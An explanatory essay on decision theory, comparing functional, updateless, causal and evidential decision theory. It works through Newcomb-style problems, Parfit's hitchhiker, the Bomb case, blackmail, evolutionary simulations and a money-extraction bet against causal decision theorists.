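Demski nonetheless calls the method a "dirty trick", because it works only if somebody chooses the right moment to commit. The agent has to commit before it learns the forecast, but if it commits too early, its beliefs may be absurd. The mathematical guarantees for logical inductors apply to the long run and barely constrain beliefs in the first hour. Richard Ngo asked in a comment why the agent couldn't use an even earlier stage of its thinking to choose the moment. That could help if the earlier stage had reasonable beliefs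 about timing, but someone would still have to decide how long that stage should last.

With the usual prizes, a mistaken commitment to one-boxing costs the agent only $1,000, for instance when the forecast turns out to have depended on a gene. The loss can be much larger if the sure prize is itself the result of a long calculation. Suppose the agent estimates that prize at $1,000 after an hour and commits itself to taking only the opaque box, but the calculation later gives $2,000,000. Even if the opaque box is full, the agent gets $1,000,000 less than it could have had from the transparent box alone.

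The agent could have adopted a more careful policy, such as taking one box unless the sure prize turns out to be larger than a million. But the predictor may be unable to finish calculating the prize. It then couldn't tell what the agent will do, and might leave the opaque box empty. A policy that makes good use of later thinking is harder for a weak predictor to foresee, so the agent may have to give up some flexibility to make itself predictable.

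The agent may even need to commit before it has begun to think. Demski imagines a creator who builds an agent only after checking that it will plant flowers, which the agent dislikes doing but prefers to never existing. If the agent chose a policy before knowing whether it existed, it would agree to plant them. But its starting axioms may already imply that it exists, in which case committing sooner doesn't help.

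Early commitment fails completely in a problem called Troll Bridge. The agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses as an experiment, which it occasionally does to learn about its options. Demski sketches an argument, which he had not checked in detail, that the agent will use Löb's theorem to convince itself that crossing is always a bad idea. Committing earlier only postpones this, because the early stage gets longer as the agent faces larger versions of the problem, and eventually it is long enough for the agent to reach that conclusion.

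Committing early does the most harm when several agents do it. In the number-writing game, a UDT agent would like to commit to 9 before its opponent decides anything. If two UDT agents both do this, each gets nothing. Each could avoid this by learning more about the other first, but an agent that waited would risk having to settle for $1. Both therefore have a reason to decide quickly, when they know least about each other. Early policy selection provides only partial updatelessness, and *Doubts about Updatelessness* questions whether an agent could ever be updateless about everything.

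### Whether the problem is fair

No decision theory can do well in every situation, because someone could reward only agents who choose the first option in alphabetical order. Advocates of FDT therefore test theories on "fair" problems, in which the payoff depends on what the agent decides, not how. Newcomb's problem is fair if the predictor's forecast depends only on the agent's choice. In *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a "fair" problem?*, Chris Leong doubts that agent simulates predictor is fair. If the predictor can understand only simple programs, two agents that both take one box may receive different amounts because one of them is more complicated.

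Some readers of Slepnev's post called the problem ill-posed. One argued that a predictor should be allowed to examine only an agent's strategy (what it does in each situation), not the theory that produced the strategy. Another complained that the post didn't specify what the predictor does if it finds no proof. A third thought the predictor's advantage was unfair because the agent couldn't have the same one. If each side's axioms implied that the other's were consistent, each could prove its own consistency, and by Gödel's theorem both systems would be inconsistent. Slepnev replied that arguing about assumptions is less productive than exploring what follows from them.

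The contributor who claimed the number-writing game prefers to call a problem fair if it captures something about real problems, and thinks this one does so for bargaining. People gain by being too stubborn or too simple for a cleverer opponent to influence. Leong accepts that such situations matter but suspects that a theory that handled them well would do worse elsewhere. The other contributor answers that an agent could first identify the kind of problem it faces and then use the theory that suits it. This would work only if the agent could identify the problem quickly enough for a weak predictor to follow.

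The problem also looks fairer if the agent faces it many times. A predictor that learns from earlier rounds will eventually recognise any agent that reliably takes one box, however complicated its program is, so only the agent's pattern of choices matters. This helps less if the agent expects to face the problem only once. Its choice then has no later predictions to influence, and a predictor that knows this may expect it to take both boxes.

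Whether the limited predictor problem is fair depends on what counts as the agent's decision. Two programs that both choose one box receive different payoffs if only one of them finishes within N steps. If the decision is only which boxes to take, the problem is unfair. But a program that can control its running time also decides how long to think, and the predictor treats all programs that make the same two decisions alike. On this broader view the problem is fair, and an agent that thinks for too long has made a poor choice. That choice is excusable only when N has no shorter description, because then the agent can't find the proof it needs within N steps.

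## Following a policy after the predictor has visibly erred

An agent who sees the forecast before choosing knows exactly how much she will lose by keeping to her policy. With a perfect predictor, some policies never lead to a loss. For example, a blackmailer who could foresee every refusal would never threaten an agent who always refuses to give in. A blackmailer who sometimes predicts wrongly will occasionally threaten her anyway, and she must then decide whether to follow a policy that was meant to prevent the threat.

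### Two transparent boxes

In the version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, which Yudkowsky and Soares credit to Drescher, the predictor puts in the million if it forecasts that the agent, on seeing two full boxes, would leave the thousand behind. If she finds the million missing, she can take the thousand whatever her policy is, because the forecast wasn't about that case. Her two main policies are therefore worth:

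- R × M + (1 − R) × K if she would leave the thousand;
- K + (1 − R) × M if she would take both full boxes.

At an accuracy of 0.99, the expected payoff is $990,010 for a policy of leaving the thousand only when the million is visible, and $11,000 for a policy of always taking both boxes. FDT and UDT agents compare these payoffs even while looking at the million, so they leave the thousand. EDT and CDT recommend taking both boxes because they evaluate the choice given what the agent sees.

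An EDT agent would do better not to look. If she wore a blindfold and the predictor could forecast her blindfolded choice equally well, she would take one box and expect $990,000. She should be willing to pay up to $979,000 for the blindfold. Yudkowsky and Soares find it alarming that a theory of rational choice recommends paying to avoid accurate information.

The predictor's mistakes do little harm here, since an agent who finds the million missing still collects the thousand. They matter more if the predictor instead forecasts what she would do on seeing an empty box, and fills the box if it expects her to leave the thousand even then. A policy of leaving the thousand when the box is empty and taking everything when it is full is worth R × (M + K), or $990,990 when R is 0.99. A policy of taking the thousand even when the box is empty is again worth only $11,000. If the predictor were perfect,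 an agent with the better policy would never see an empty box. When R is 0.99, she sees one in about one game in a hundred, and she gets nothing in that game if she follows her policy.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

The philosopher Derek Parfit devised a problem with the same structure as the first of these. An agent is dying in the desert and has no money with her. A driver offers her a lift to the city if she will pay on arrival, but cannot make her pay. Let V be the value of the rescue to her, P the fare, and R the probability that the driver judges her correctly.

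An agent who would pay gets a lift with probability R and is then better off by V − P. An agent who would not pay gets a lift only if the driver misjudges her, which has probability 1 − R, and then keeps the whole of V. Paying is the better policy when

R × (V − P) > (1 − R) × V,

which simplifies to R > V/(2V − P). With V = $1,000,000 and P = $1,000, the threshold is about 0.50025. The first transparent-box problem has the same threshold, with M in place of V and K in place of P.

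In Yudkowsky and Soares's version the driver detects lies with 99 per cent accuracy. Being someone who pays is then worth $989,010, and being someone who doesn't is worth $10,000. The policy of paying can be worthwhile at a high fare even if the driver is a poor judge of character. The highest worthwhile fare is about $889,000 at 90 per cent accuracy, $333,000 at 60 per cent and $39,000 at 51 per cent.

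Once the agent has reached the city, neither EDT nor CDT recommends paying. Paying can't cause a rescue that has already happened, so a CDT agent keeps her money. An EDT agent already knows that she has escaped, so she would learn from paying only that she is $1,000 poorer. Learning that she would pay might be good news if she didn't yet know whether she had escaped. If either agent can foresee this reasoning in the desert, she can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver will leave her there 99 times in 100.

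A commenter on *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* doubts that FDT would recommend paying a human driver either. The driver notices facial expressions that correlate with the agent's decision but doesn't run anything like her algorithm. Suppose the driver's judgement tracks her decision with probability d, and otherwise the driver gives her a lift with probability b whatever she would do. Paying is then the better policy when

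d × (V − P) > (1 − d) × b × P.

As with the gene test, FDT recommends keeping the money if d is zero, but it recommends paying even if her face reveals her intentions only very rarely. If b is one half, a d of about 0.0005 is enough for FDT to recommend paying. Even if the driver rescues everyone whose decision he can't read, 0.001 is enough.

Many people who would take both transparent boxes would still pay the driver. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest this may be because cheating someone who saved your life seems wrong. If honesty is worth more than $1,000 to the agent, CDT recommends paying, just as FDT does. Critics of FDT have therefore described a case with nobody to repay. A predictor puts everyone to sleep and wakes only those it expects to cut off one of their own legs, for no benefit, thirty years after waking. If the predictor is 99.9 per cent accurate and waking is worth much more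 than a leg, FDT recommends the amputation. The critics object that someone who has been awake for thirty years has no need to make her waking more likely.

### The bomb in the left-hand box

MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* describes a case in which following the policy kills the agent. She must take one of two open boxes. Taking Right costs $100. Taking Left is free, but Left contains a bomb that will certainly burn her slowly to death if she takes it. A long-dead predictor simulated her, then put the bomb in Left if the simulation took Right and left the box empty if the simulation took Left. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases. It left a note explaining that it had predicted she would take Right. She is the last person in the universe and will never face another predictor.

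EDT and CDT recommend paying the $100. FDT recommends taking Left, because if the agent's decision procedure chose Left, the simulation would almost certainly have chosen it too, and there would have been no bomb. MacAskill thinks this violates Guaranteed Payoffs, which he considers a minimal requirement on any decision theory. Under this principle, an agent who knows the state of the world and the result of each act should choose the act with the best result. He adds that similar principles would cover an agent who is only nearly certain.

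FDT's advice depends on the predictor's error rate. Let e be the error rate and L the loss from burning to death, expressed in dollars. An agent with the policy of taking Left pays nothing unless the predictor errs, so the policy costs her e × L on average. An agent who would take Right on seeing a bomb pays $100 in nearly every case. Taking Left is therefore the better policy only while e × L is below $100. (The exact figure is $100 × (1 − e), because a mistaken forecast of Left saves the second agent the fee.)

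At MacAskill's error rate, Left is the better policy unless L is more than $10²⁶. People don't usually put a price on their lives, but they do accept small risks to save money. Someone who would accept a one-in-a-million chance of this death to save $10, but not to save less, is treating L as $10 million. Her results would be:

| Error rate | Average cost of taking Left | Average cost of taking Right | FDT recommends |
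|---|---|---|---|
| One in a trillion trillion | far below one cent | $100 | Left |
| One in a million | $10 | $100 | Left |
| One in 10,000 | $1,000 | $99.99 | Right |
| One in 100 | $100,000 | $99 | Right |

FDT's advice reverses when the predictor's error rate reaches about one in 100,000. If the predictor errs once in 10,000 cases, an FDT agent who sees the bomb pays the $100, as MacAskill would. MacAskill can reply that a theory shouldn't need this calculation to tell an agent to avoid a bomb she can see.

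Another commenter on MacAskill's essay points out that the advice also depends on what the simulated agent saw. If the simulation saw an empty Left box, it would have taken Left. The forecast would then have depended only on what the agent does when there is no bomb, so she could plan to take Left if it is empty and Right if Left holds the bomb. UDT recommends this plan, which removes the conflict. FDT recommends taking Left and burning only if the predictor modelled her reaction to seeing the bomb.

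Some defenders reply that she can't be sure she isn't the simulation. This reply changes MacAskill's case, in which she knows that taking Left will kill her, and it works only for an agent who is already inclined to take Left. Suppose she cares only about what happens to the real person. If she expects to take Right, both the real person and the simulation would see a bomb, so she should think she is equally likely to be either. CDT would then recommend Left only if burning to death were less bad than losing $200. If she is firmly disposed to take Left, the simulation always sees a bomb but the real person almost never does. Seeing a bomb then makes her nearly certain that she is the simulation, and even CDT recommends Left.

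### Refusing a blackmailer who has made a mistake

Defenders of FDT often compare Bomb to blackmail, where refusing to pay seems less strange. In Yudkowsky and Soares's example, a blackmailer can start a program that will publish damaging information about the agent unless the agent sends $1,000 within a day. Publication would cost the agent $1,000,000 and also incriminate the blackmailer, so the blackmailer starts the program only if she expects the agent to pay.

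Suppose the blackmailer always recognises people who would pay but mistakes a refuser for a payer with probability e. A payer loses $1,000 every time, while a refuser loses $1,000,000 × e on average, so refusing is the better policy when e is below 0.001. If e is 0.0009, refusing costs an average of $900, and an FDT agent refuses even after she has received the letter and knows that the blackmailer has misjudged her. She pays if e is 0.0011, because refusing then costs an average of $1,100.

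Refusing a blackmailer is a worthwhile policy only if the blackmailer very rarely errs in predicting who will refuse, because each error makes the refuser lose a very large sum. This condition is much more demanding than the hitchhiker's, since someone who keeps to the policy of paying the driver loses only a small fare.

| Policy | Known cost of keeping to it | Accuracy needed |
|---|---|---|
| Pay the driver | $1,000 | above 50.025% |
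| Refuse to pay the blackmailer $1,000 | $1,000,000 | above 99.9% |
| Take the bombed box, if L is $10 million | $10 million | above 99.999% |

A human blackmailer who misjudged one refuser in a hundred would cost refusers $10,000 each on average, so FDT would recommend paying her the $1,000. Refusing would be the better policy against her only if publication cost less than $100,000. So FDT resists blackmail in fewer cases than its advocates sometimes suggest.

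In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz, a decision theorist who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, rejects the advice to refuse even when the blackmailer is extremely reliable. In his example, the victim can avoid ruin by paying $1 once and is certain never to face anything similar again, so refusing can't deter future threats. FDT values refusal because people who refuse rarely receive threats. Schwarz answers, "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." He also finds it odd that nearly all the value FDT gives to refusing comes from cases in which there is no demand to refuse.

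Defenders reply that in strategic situations a player must often accept a loss in one case to do better in others. Hackers who encrypt a company's data and demand a ransom gain nothing if the company won't pay, so they have a reason to leave alone a company known to refuse. If they attack it by mistake, it bears a loss that its policy made unlikely. The example shows how a good policy can require a costly refusal. But it won't persuade Schwarz, who thinks the victim should pay even after such an attack. He concedes that neither side can prove its judgement from premises the other accepts.

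Schwarz proposes another way to design an agent who resists blackmail. A CDT agent with enough pride, or enough desire for revenge, would rather suffer exposure than give in. With Yudkowsky and Soares's figures, giving in would have to feel at least as bad to her as losing another $999,000. She refuses because she prefers the result, so she doesn't act against her own interests as she sees them. But she refuses however inaccurate the blackmailer is. If the blackmailer misjudges one refuser in ten, she still refuses, whereas an FDT agent would pay and save $99,000 on average. Pride also gives her no reason to take the box with the bomb, because there is nobody to defy in that case.

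### FDT as a theory of commitment

A proposal from July 2026 keeps FDT's advice but drops the claim that the recommended act is itself rational. Nearly everyone agrees that an agent who could bind herself in advance to refuse blackmail should do so. Since she can't foresee every such situation, the proposal recommends a single general commitment to do whatever it would have been good to bind herself to do in advance. Decision theory would still cover which acts are rational, and a separate "commitment theory" would cover what the general commitment requires.

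On this reading, someone facing the bomb can admit that taking Left is irrational and take it anyway, out of loyalty to her earlier self. She doesn't have to believe that she can change the past or that other versions of her exist. This makes her choice easier to understand, just as we can understand someone who keeps a ruinous promise.

The proposal depends on when she commits. If she commits before the predictor studies her, she can influence the forecast, and CDT recommends committing as long as e × L is below $100. If the predictor has already made the forecast, it's too late to influence it, so CDT gives her no reason to commit to burning. FDT recommends Left in both cases. The proposal's author expects this difference to matter little to people, because hardly anyone has had a predictor study them closely enough beforehand. In MacAskill's story, though, the long-dead predictor may well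 have made the forecast before she considered committing.

People may also be unable to commit themselves this way, just as they may be unable to intend to drink Kavka's toxin. A commenter on *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* points out that someone who resolves to wash the dishes tomorrow still has to decide tomorrow whether to wash them. The earlier resolution is only advice from a past self. An agent who would abandon her commitment when she saw the bomb was never committed to taking Left, and the predictor's forecast was correct.

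### Judging the act or the policy

MacAskill thinks much of the dispute arises because the two sides are evaluating different things. In chess, the aim is to checkmate the opponent's king, but players also need working rules, such as not bringing the queen out too early. Similarly, a theory can define what makes an act right without specifying which rules people should use to decide. He reads EDT and CDT as theories of right acts, and thinks FDT's supporters are mainly looking for the best decision procedure to have.

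He proposes a "global" version of CDT that evaluates acts, characters and rules separately by their effects. On this version, it can be good to be the sort of person who refuses blackmail, even though the right act once the threat arrives is to pay. In Bomb, it can be good to have a disposition to take Left, if the agent can acquire one before the forecast, even though the act of taking Left is wrong. He denies that this makes one thing both rational and irrational, because the disposition and the act are different.

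Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it should also be rational to behave predictably as if one had done so. They prefer to reserve the word "rational" for decision procedures that the best theory of choice endorses. They object that, by causal decision theory's (CDT's) own standard, agents should stop using CDT before they face future problems of this kind. Some causal theorists, including Joyce, accept this implication and see nothing wrong with a rational agent wanting to become a different sort of agent.

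Defenders and critics of taking Left can agree that, before the forecast, an agent who will take Left has better prospects than one who will take Right, and that taking Left once the bomb is there will kill her. Defenders think the better prospects settle what it is rational to do, while critics think the fatal outcome does. The critics' position seems stronger if the question is what this person should do with the options she has left. The defenders' position seems stronger if someone is choosing how an agent will respond to everything it might see, because a plan to take Right if there is a bomb in Left will usually lead the predictor to put one there.

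People who agree to judge policies can still disagree about what information to judge them by. Demski, defending UDT in reply to MacAskill, says that nobody should pose a decision problem without specifying how agents come to be in it. He evaluates an agent's policy using the probability that this process gives to each situation she might face. In Bomb, a mistaken forecast is extraordinarily unlikely by this measure. MacAskill instead describes the problem from the point of view of someone who has already seen the bomb, and he doesn't find it compelling to judge her by how she would do in situations she isn't in.

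A policy-level theory can set aside even an agent's knowledge that he exists. Schwarz imagines a man who is sure that having children would make him miserable, but believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist. He would rather exist miserably than not exist, so FDT recommends that he have children, although he already exists and his choice can't change that.

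Even a small doubt about the predictor can make it matter whether the agent decides from her initial probabilities or updates on what she sees. Suppose that L is $10 million and that, before seeing the boxes, she gives a one-in-a-million chance to the predictor being a fraud who places bombs by tossing a coin. Taking Left would then cost her about $5 on average, much less than $100, so UDT recommends Left. But if she is disposed to take Left, a fraud is far more likely to have placed the bomb than a predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion cases. Once she sees the bomb, she should be almost certain that the forecast had nothing to do with how she decides. If she updated on seeing it and used FDT's account of dependence, she would take Right. UDT would still recommend Left, unless her initial probability of fraud had been above about one in 50,000.

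## Which agents end up with more money

Defenders of FDT and UDT judge a policy by what its followers can expect to receive. One-boxers have long used a similar standard against CDT in the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument, which shares its name with a 1981 paper by the causal theorist David Lewis. *Success-First Decision Theories* (Greene 2018) quotes a careful version by the philosopher Christopher Meacham, according to which we have a reason, though not a conclusive one, to prefer one theory to another if we expect its users to be generally richer. Against a predictor with 90% accuracy, one-boxers average $900,000 and two-boxers $101,000.

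Causal theorists reply that two-boxers were offered less. A two-boxer who found the opaque box empty could have had $1,000 at most, and she took it. A one-boxer who found the million could have had $1,001,000 by taking both boxes. Two-boxers always get all the money available to them, while one-boxers always get $1,000 less than they could have.

Greene rejects the further reply that the set-up rewards irrationality, because the predictor pays anyone it expects to one-box, whatever their reasons. He would prefer causal theorists to accept that rational agents sometimes end up worse off. He also points out that the argument can be turned against EDT. When both boxes are transparent, EDT and CDT agents both tend to leave with $1,000, while someone who would leave the thousand behind tends to end up richer.

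### The same results sorted two ways

Both sides can accept the figures in the table, which shows the average winnings of 1,000 one-boxers and 1,000 two-boxers who faced a predictor with 0.9 accuracy.

| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxers | $1,000,000 (900 people) | $0 (100 people) | $900,000 |
| Two-boxers | $1,001,000 (100 people) | $1,000 (900 people) | $101,000 |

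Two-boxers get more money in each column, but one-boxers get more on average because most of them are in the column with the million. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. It also occurs in Neal's example of a predictor who sorts people into two groups.

Doctors face the same problem. If a hospital gives a drug mainly to its sickest patients, those who take it may die more often overall, even though it helps both severe and mild cases. The doctor should compare patients who were equally ill before treatment, because the drug could not have affected how ill they were then. But suppose the drug works by lowering blood pressure, and the patients are grouped by their blood pressure a week after treatment. The drug may then seem useless within each group, because grouping patients this way removes the difference the drug made. In that case, the doctor should use the overall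 figures.

If the thing we are evaluating has no effect on the forecast, we should compare people within each column. This applies to the choice of boxes, which comes after the forecast and can't affect it. A long-standing disposition to one-box might well have affected the forecast, and if it did, we should compare the overall averages.

The causal theorist's comparison also depends on the predictor making mistakes. With a fallible predictor, some two-boxers find the million, and they end up with more money than anyone else in the table. If the predictor were perfect, two of the four cells would be empty, and nobody could observe a two-boxer who found the million.

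### Experiments on acts and on dispositions

Greene proposes that decision theorists should think like researchers testing a medicine. They should decide what to vary, keep other influences from distorting the result, and see how people's winnings change. The experiments are usually imaginary, since the problem's description settles how they would turn out. Greene thinks people disagree about Newcomb's problem because they have different experiments in mind.

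The table applies his idea to two predictors. Both have an accuracy of 0.9 when people choose for themselves, but one relies on group statistics and the other examines each person's disposition.

| What the researchers do | Group statistics | Examines dispositions |
|---|---|---|
| Let people choose for themselves | One-boxers ahead by $799,000 | One-boxers ahead by $799,000 |
| Assign choices at random after the forecast | Two-boxers ahead by $1,000 | Two-boxers ahead by $1,000 |
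| Assign dispositions at random before the forecast | Two-boxers ahead by $1,000 | One-boxers ahead by $799,000 |

EDT agents care about the top row and CDT agents about the middle row. Greene suggests that people who would one-box even with transparent boxes are thinking of the experiment in the bottom row, where researchers vary how people decide. Only that experiment distinguishes the two predictors. It also supports smoking in the lesion case, because giving someone a different decision theory would not give her a lesion or remove one.

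Greene sets three conditions for a proper test:

- The agents have accurate beliefs about their situation.
- They have as much thinking power as they need.
- The payoffs don't depend on which theory an agent follows, except through what the theory leads her to do.

He compares violating the last condition to running a trial in which someone poisons every patient who receives a flu treatment. Those patients would do worse than patients given a placebo, but the trial would not show how well the treatment works.

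The condition about beliefs matters because Nozick's original description mentions only the agent's confidence in the predictor. An agent can be confident in an inaccurate predictor, and one-boxers end up richer only if the predictor really is accurate. In Shafir and Tversky's experiment, for example, participants read an impressive accuracy figure for a program that did not exist.

The result can also depend on whether researchers assign dispositions to individuals or to whole groups. For example, a predictor might fill the box for everyone in towns where most people would one-box. If researchers persuade a few scattered individuals to become one-boxers, no town's forecast changes, so each of them loses $1,000. If they persuade most people in half of the towns, everyone in those towns gets the million. Vaccine trials can have the same problem, because vaccinating a whole village protects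 people in a way that vaccinating one villager doesn't. A causal theorist will say that a participant decides only for herself, while a defender of FDT will ask how many of her neighbours reason exactly as she does.

The result also depends on when the comparison starts. Greene starts it when the agent could first adopt a decision theory. If the prediction came before she was born, he thinks the comparison would test whatever produced her rather than the rationality of her decisions. FDT could still recommend one-boxing in such a case if the predictor had worked out how she would reason. Greene mentions FDT as a possible improvement on earlier theories of this type but leaves it to be tested.

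Greene finds those earlier theories promising but flawed. Edward McClennen's "resolute chooser" sticks to her plans, but she takes both boxes if nobody warned her about the prediction, because she had no chance to make a plan. Under Meacham's theory, an agent should do what she would have bound herself to do before she had any evidence. As Greene reads it, the theory's advice depends on how likely she would have thought it that the prediction was still to come, if she had known nothing. He suspects that no theory earns its followers the most money in every fair test.

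These experiments can establish whether a particular predictor responds to people's dispositions, but not which row of the table should guide someone standing in front of the boxes. A causal theorist can therefore accept the whole table and still take both boxes.

### An agent whose policy the predictor can read

A computer experiment mentioned earlier puts such a comparison into practice. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, the transparent box holds $1 and the opaque box holds $10 or nothing. The agent's policy is a probability p of taking one box. The predictor reads this policy and forecasts one-boxing with probability

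f = p × (2α − 1) + (1 − α),

where α is its accuracy, from 0.5 to 1. The agent collects $10 whenever the box is full and another $1 whenever it takes both, so its expected reward is 10 × f + (1 − p). Substituting for f gives

10 × (1 − α) + 1 + p × (20α − 11).

The agent controls only p, so it should make p as large as possible if 20α is greater than 11 and as small as possible if 20α is less than 11. The best policy is therefore to always take one box when α is above 0.55 and always take both when α is below 0.55.

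| Accuracy α | Always take both | Always take one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $6.00 | $5.00 |
| 0.55 | $5.50 | $5.50 |
| 0.6 | $5.00 | $6.00 |
| 0.75 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| 0.9 | $2.00 | $9.00 |
| 1 | $1.00 | $10.00 |

The paper's plots of reward and one-boxing rate, averaged over 1,000 episodes, match this calculation. The simulated agent takes both boxes when α is below 0.55 and one box when α is above 0.55, and earns the best available reward. At exactly 0.55, its one-boxing rate doesn't affect its reward.

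The agent is "infra-Bayesian", which means that when it can't assign a probability to some possibility, it chooses the policy with the best worst-case result. This rule doesn't seem to affect the agent's choice in Newcomb's problem, because the programmers gave the agent both the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy. Any program that calculated the expected reward of each policy would have made the same choice.

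The Newcomb experiment doesn't appear to have included any "classical decision theory agents", although the paper's abstract says that its agent outperforms them. The paper compares its agent with CDT and EDT only in words. A CDT agent would earn the amounts in the "always take both" column. An EDT agent would also switch at 0.55 and earn as much as the infra-Bayesian agent. The paper accepts that EDT one-boxes here but holds that it does so for the wrong reason, a claim that can't be tested by comparing rewards.

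The experiment also assumes that the prediction tracks the agent's decision procedure, because the program passes the agent's policy to the predictor and the formula bases the forecast on it. Changing from never one-boxing to always one-boxing raises the chance of a full box by 2α − 1, which is the tracking probability d. If the predictor instead used the average one-boxing rate of earlier models from the same factory, f would be the same whatever this agent did. Taking both boxes would then earn $1 more at every accuracy, and an agent that still used the original formula would lose that dollar whenever α was above 0.55.

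An agent that had to learn from its own results could do badly even against the predictor that reads its policy. If the agent one-boxes half the time when α is 0.9, the box is full half the time, and the forecast is independent of which act the agent selects on each occasion. One-boxing therefore averages $5 and two-boxing $6. If the agent responds by two-boxing more often, the box is full less often, but two-boxing is still $1 better than one-boxing. The agent ends up always two-boxing and averaging $2, although always one-boxing would have averaged $9.

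This is Simpson's paradox again, with the agent's successive policies in place of the two columns. The paper cites Bell and colleagues, who showed in 2021 that in problems like Newcomb's, programs that learn the value of each act in this way can settle only on a "ratifiable" policy. A policy is ratifiable if its acts still look best to an agent who knows she is following it. Always taking both boxes is the only ratifiable policy here.

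### Decision theories that compete for offspring

Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, simulated a population of FDT and CDT agents competing in three games. In each generation, agents with higher scores were more likely to reproduce and those with lower scores were more likely to die. A small number of agents changed type at random.

The first game was a prisoner's dilemma in which two players got 7 points each if they both cooperated and 4 each if they both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 10 and the other got 1. The population of 10,000 began with equal numbers of FDT agents, agents who always cooperated and agents who always defected, as CDT recommends. Before choosing, each player received a signal that identified the other's type correctly 90 per cent of the time. FDT agents cooperated only when the signal indicated another FDT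 agent.

Topper calculates that in the first generation FDT agents could expect 6.8 points per game, defectors 6.1 and cooperators 3.1. FDT agents then took over the population. When the signal was accurate 60 per cent of the time or less, FDT agents always defected and did no better than CDT agents. They began to win at about 65 per cent. They also won when CDT agents started with a large majority, but only because some agents changed type at random. Without those changes, the ratio stayed at about nine CDT agents to one FDT agent.

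The second game was Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, prizes of 10,000 and 1,000 points, and a predictor that was right 99 per cent of the time. FDT agents leave the smaller prize when they see both, and can expect 9,910 points. CDT agents can expect 1,100. FDT soon took over. Topper then ran the game six times with random prizes and a random accuracy above one half, and FDT took over in three of the runs. The lowest accuracy in those three was 0.689. With prizes this close together, FDT often recommends taking both boxes, as CDT does, and then neither has an advantage. If the smaller prize is half the larger one, FDT recommends taking both unless the accuracy is above two-thirds.

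In the third game, each player chose a number from 0 to 100, aiming for two-thirds of the average. A third of the players chose at random, a third followed CDT and a third followed FDT. In the first round the FDT agents chose 21.05, which was exactly right, and the CDT agents chose 23.68. The population later settled at about 78 per cent FDT and 22 per cent CDT.

This game is the weakest evidence against CDT, because Topper programmed the CDT agents to ignore one another when they estimated the average. He admits that this may make their reasoning rather shallow. CDT doesn't require agents to ignore one another. An agent can believe that her choice doesn't affect the others' choices and still accurately estimate what they will choose. If the CDT agents had done this, both types would have chosen 20 in the first round and scored the same.

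The other two games are fairer to CDT, but they assume that others can detect an agent's type or choice. The predictor in the transparent game detects what each agent would do, so a change in how an agent decides changes the forecast. In the prisoner's dilemma, defectors can't imitate the signal that FDT agents give off. If a single mutant defector could, and passed for an FDT agent 90 per cent of the time, it would average 9.4 points against FDT agents and 7.8 points overall in the first generation, a point more than the FDT agents. Its descendants would spread until agents could no longer rely on the signal.

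Topper argues that people are partly transparent to one another, as poker players know. This is plausible, and a modest degree of transparency would be enough for FDT to win these games. But the simulation assumes this transparency, which depends on people's faces and habits. FDT also won't necessarily win against every opponent, since policy-level agents can lose to weaker predictors when the agents can work out the forecast.

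Topper left out EDT because he considered it flawed and unpopular. It would have scored the same as CDT in the transparent game, and it would probably have matched FDT in the prisoner's dilemma, since an EDT agent facing another would take her own cooperation as evidence that the other would cooperate too.

### A bet that CDT accepts and loses

In Newcomb's problem, a causal theorist can say that two-boxers are poor because the predictor left them little to take. This reply is harder to make when a CDT agent pays to play a game she could have refused. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes such a game. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. The day before, the seller put $3 in each box she predicted the buyer would not buy. Her predictions are right with probability 0.75, and the buyer knows all this.

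The box the buyer chooses contains $3 only if the seller predicted the choice wrongly. The purchase is therefore worth 0.25 × $3 − $1, an average loss of 25 cents, so EDT recommends buying nothing.

Under CDT, the buyer values each box using the beliefs she holds before her choice gives her any evidence about the contents. Let p₁ and p₂ be her probabilities that the seller predicted she would buy the first or the second box, and p₀ her probability that the seller predicted no purchase. The first box is full with probability p₀ + p₂ and the second with probability p₀ + p₁. These probabilities add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them is a half or more. A box that is at least 50 per cent likely to hold $3 is worth at least $1.50, so she expects a profit of at least 50 cents from buying one of the boxes for $1. She pays the dollar, but once she takes her own choice as evidence of what the seller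 predicted, she expects to lose 25 cents.

The seller doesn't need to be nearly this accurate. If she is right with probability R, she can profit by offering any prize between $2 and 1/(1 − R) dollars. At R = 0.55, for example, she could offer $2.10. A CDT buyer would then expect to gain at least 5 cents from one of the boxes, but would lose 5.5 cents on average.

Oesterheld and Conitzer extend the game so that a CDT agent is sure to lose money. On Monday, the seller offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for 20 cents. If the agent can't bind herself to refuse on Tuesday, she expects to buy a box then and lose 25 cents on average, so she pays the 20 cents. She could have kept her money by refusing both offers.

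The buyer could defend herself by tossing a coin to choose a box. If the seller can't foresee the result, the buyer makes an average profit of at least 50 cents. But people are often poor at being unpredictable without such a device. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had won 61 per cent more often than it had lost over about 2.2 million rounds. If the buyer is a computer program whose source code the seller has read, it may be unable to act unpredictably at all. CDT also never strictly prefers the coin to the better of the two boxes. The seller could watch the buyer and empty both boxes if she takes out a coin, in which case CDT advises against using it.

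Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, rejects the assumption that CDT should use the buyer's beliefs from before she deliberates. He prefers a version on which an act must still look best at the moment of choice. As the buyer becomes confident that she will take the first box, she should come to expect it to be empty and the second to be full. She can't settle on either box, or on buying nothing, so she should remain undecided. If the seller can't foresee how her indecision will end, she makes a profit on average, whereas an EDT agent makes nothing.

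If the seller can foresee the buyer's choice, Schwarz thinks there is no stable choice. The idea that buying a box is then right doesn't appeal to him, though he could understand someone who said that rationality gives no guidance. Someone who expects to buy a box foolishly on Tuesday would be sensible to pay 20 cents on Monday to avoid the offer. This defence gives up the claim that CDT always recommends an option, and it protects only buyers whose choices the seller can't predict.

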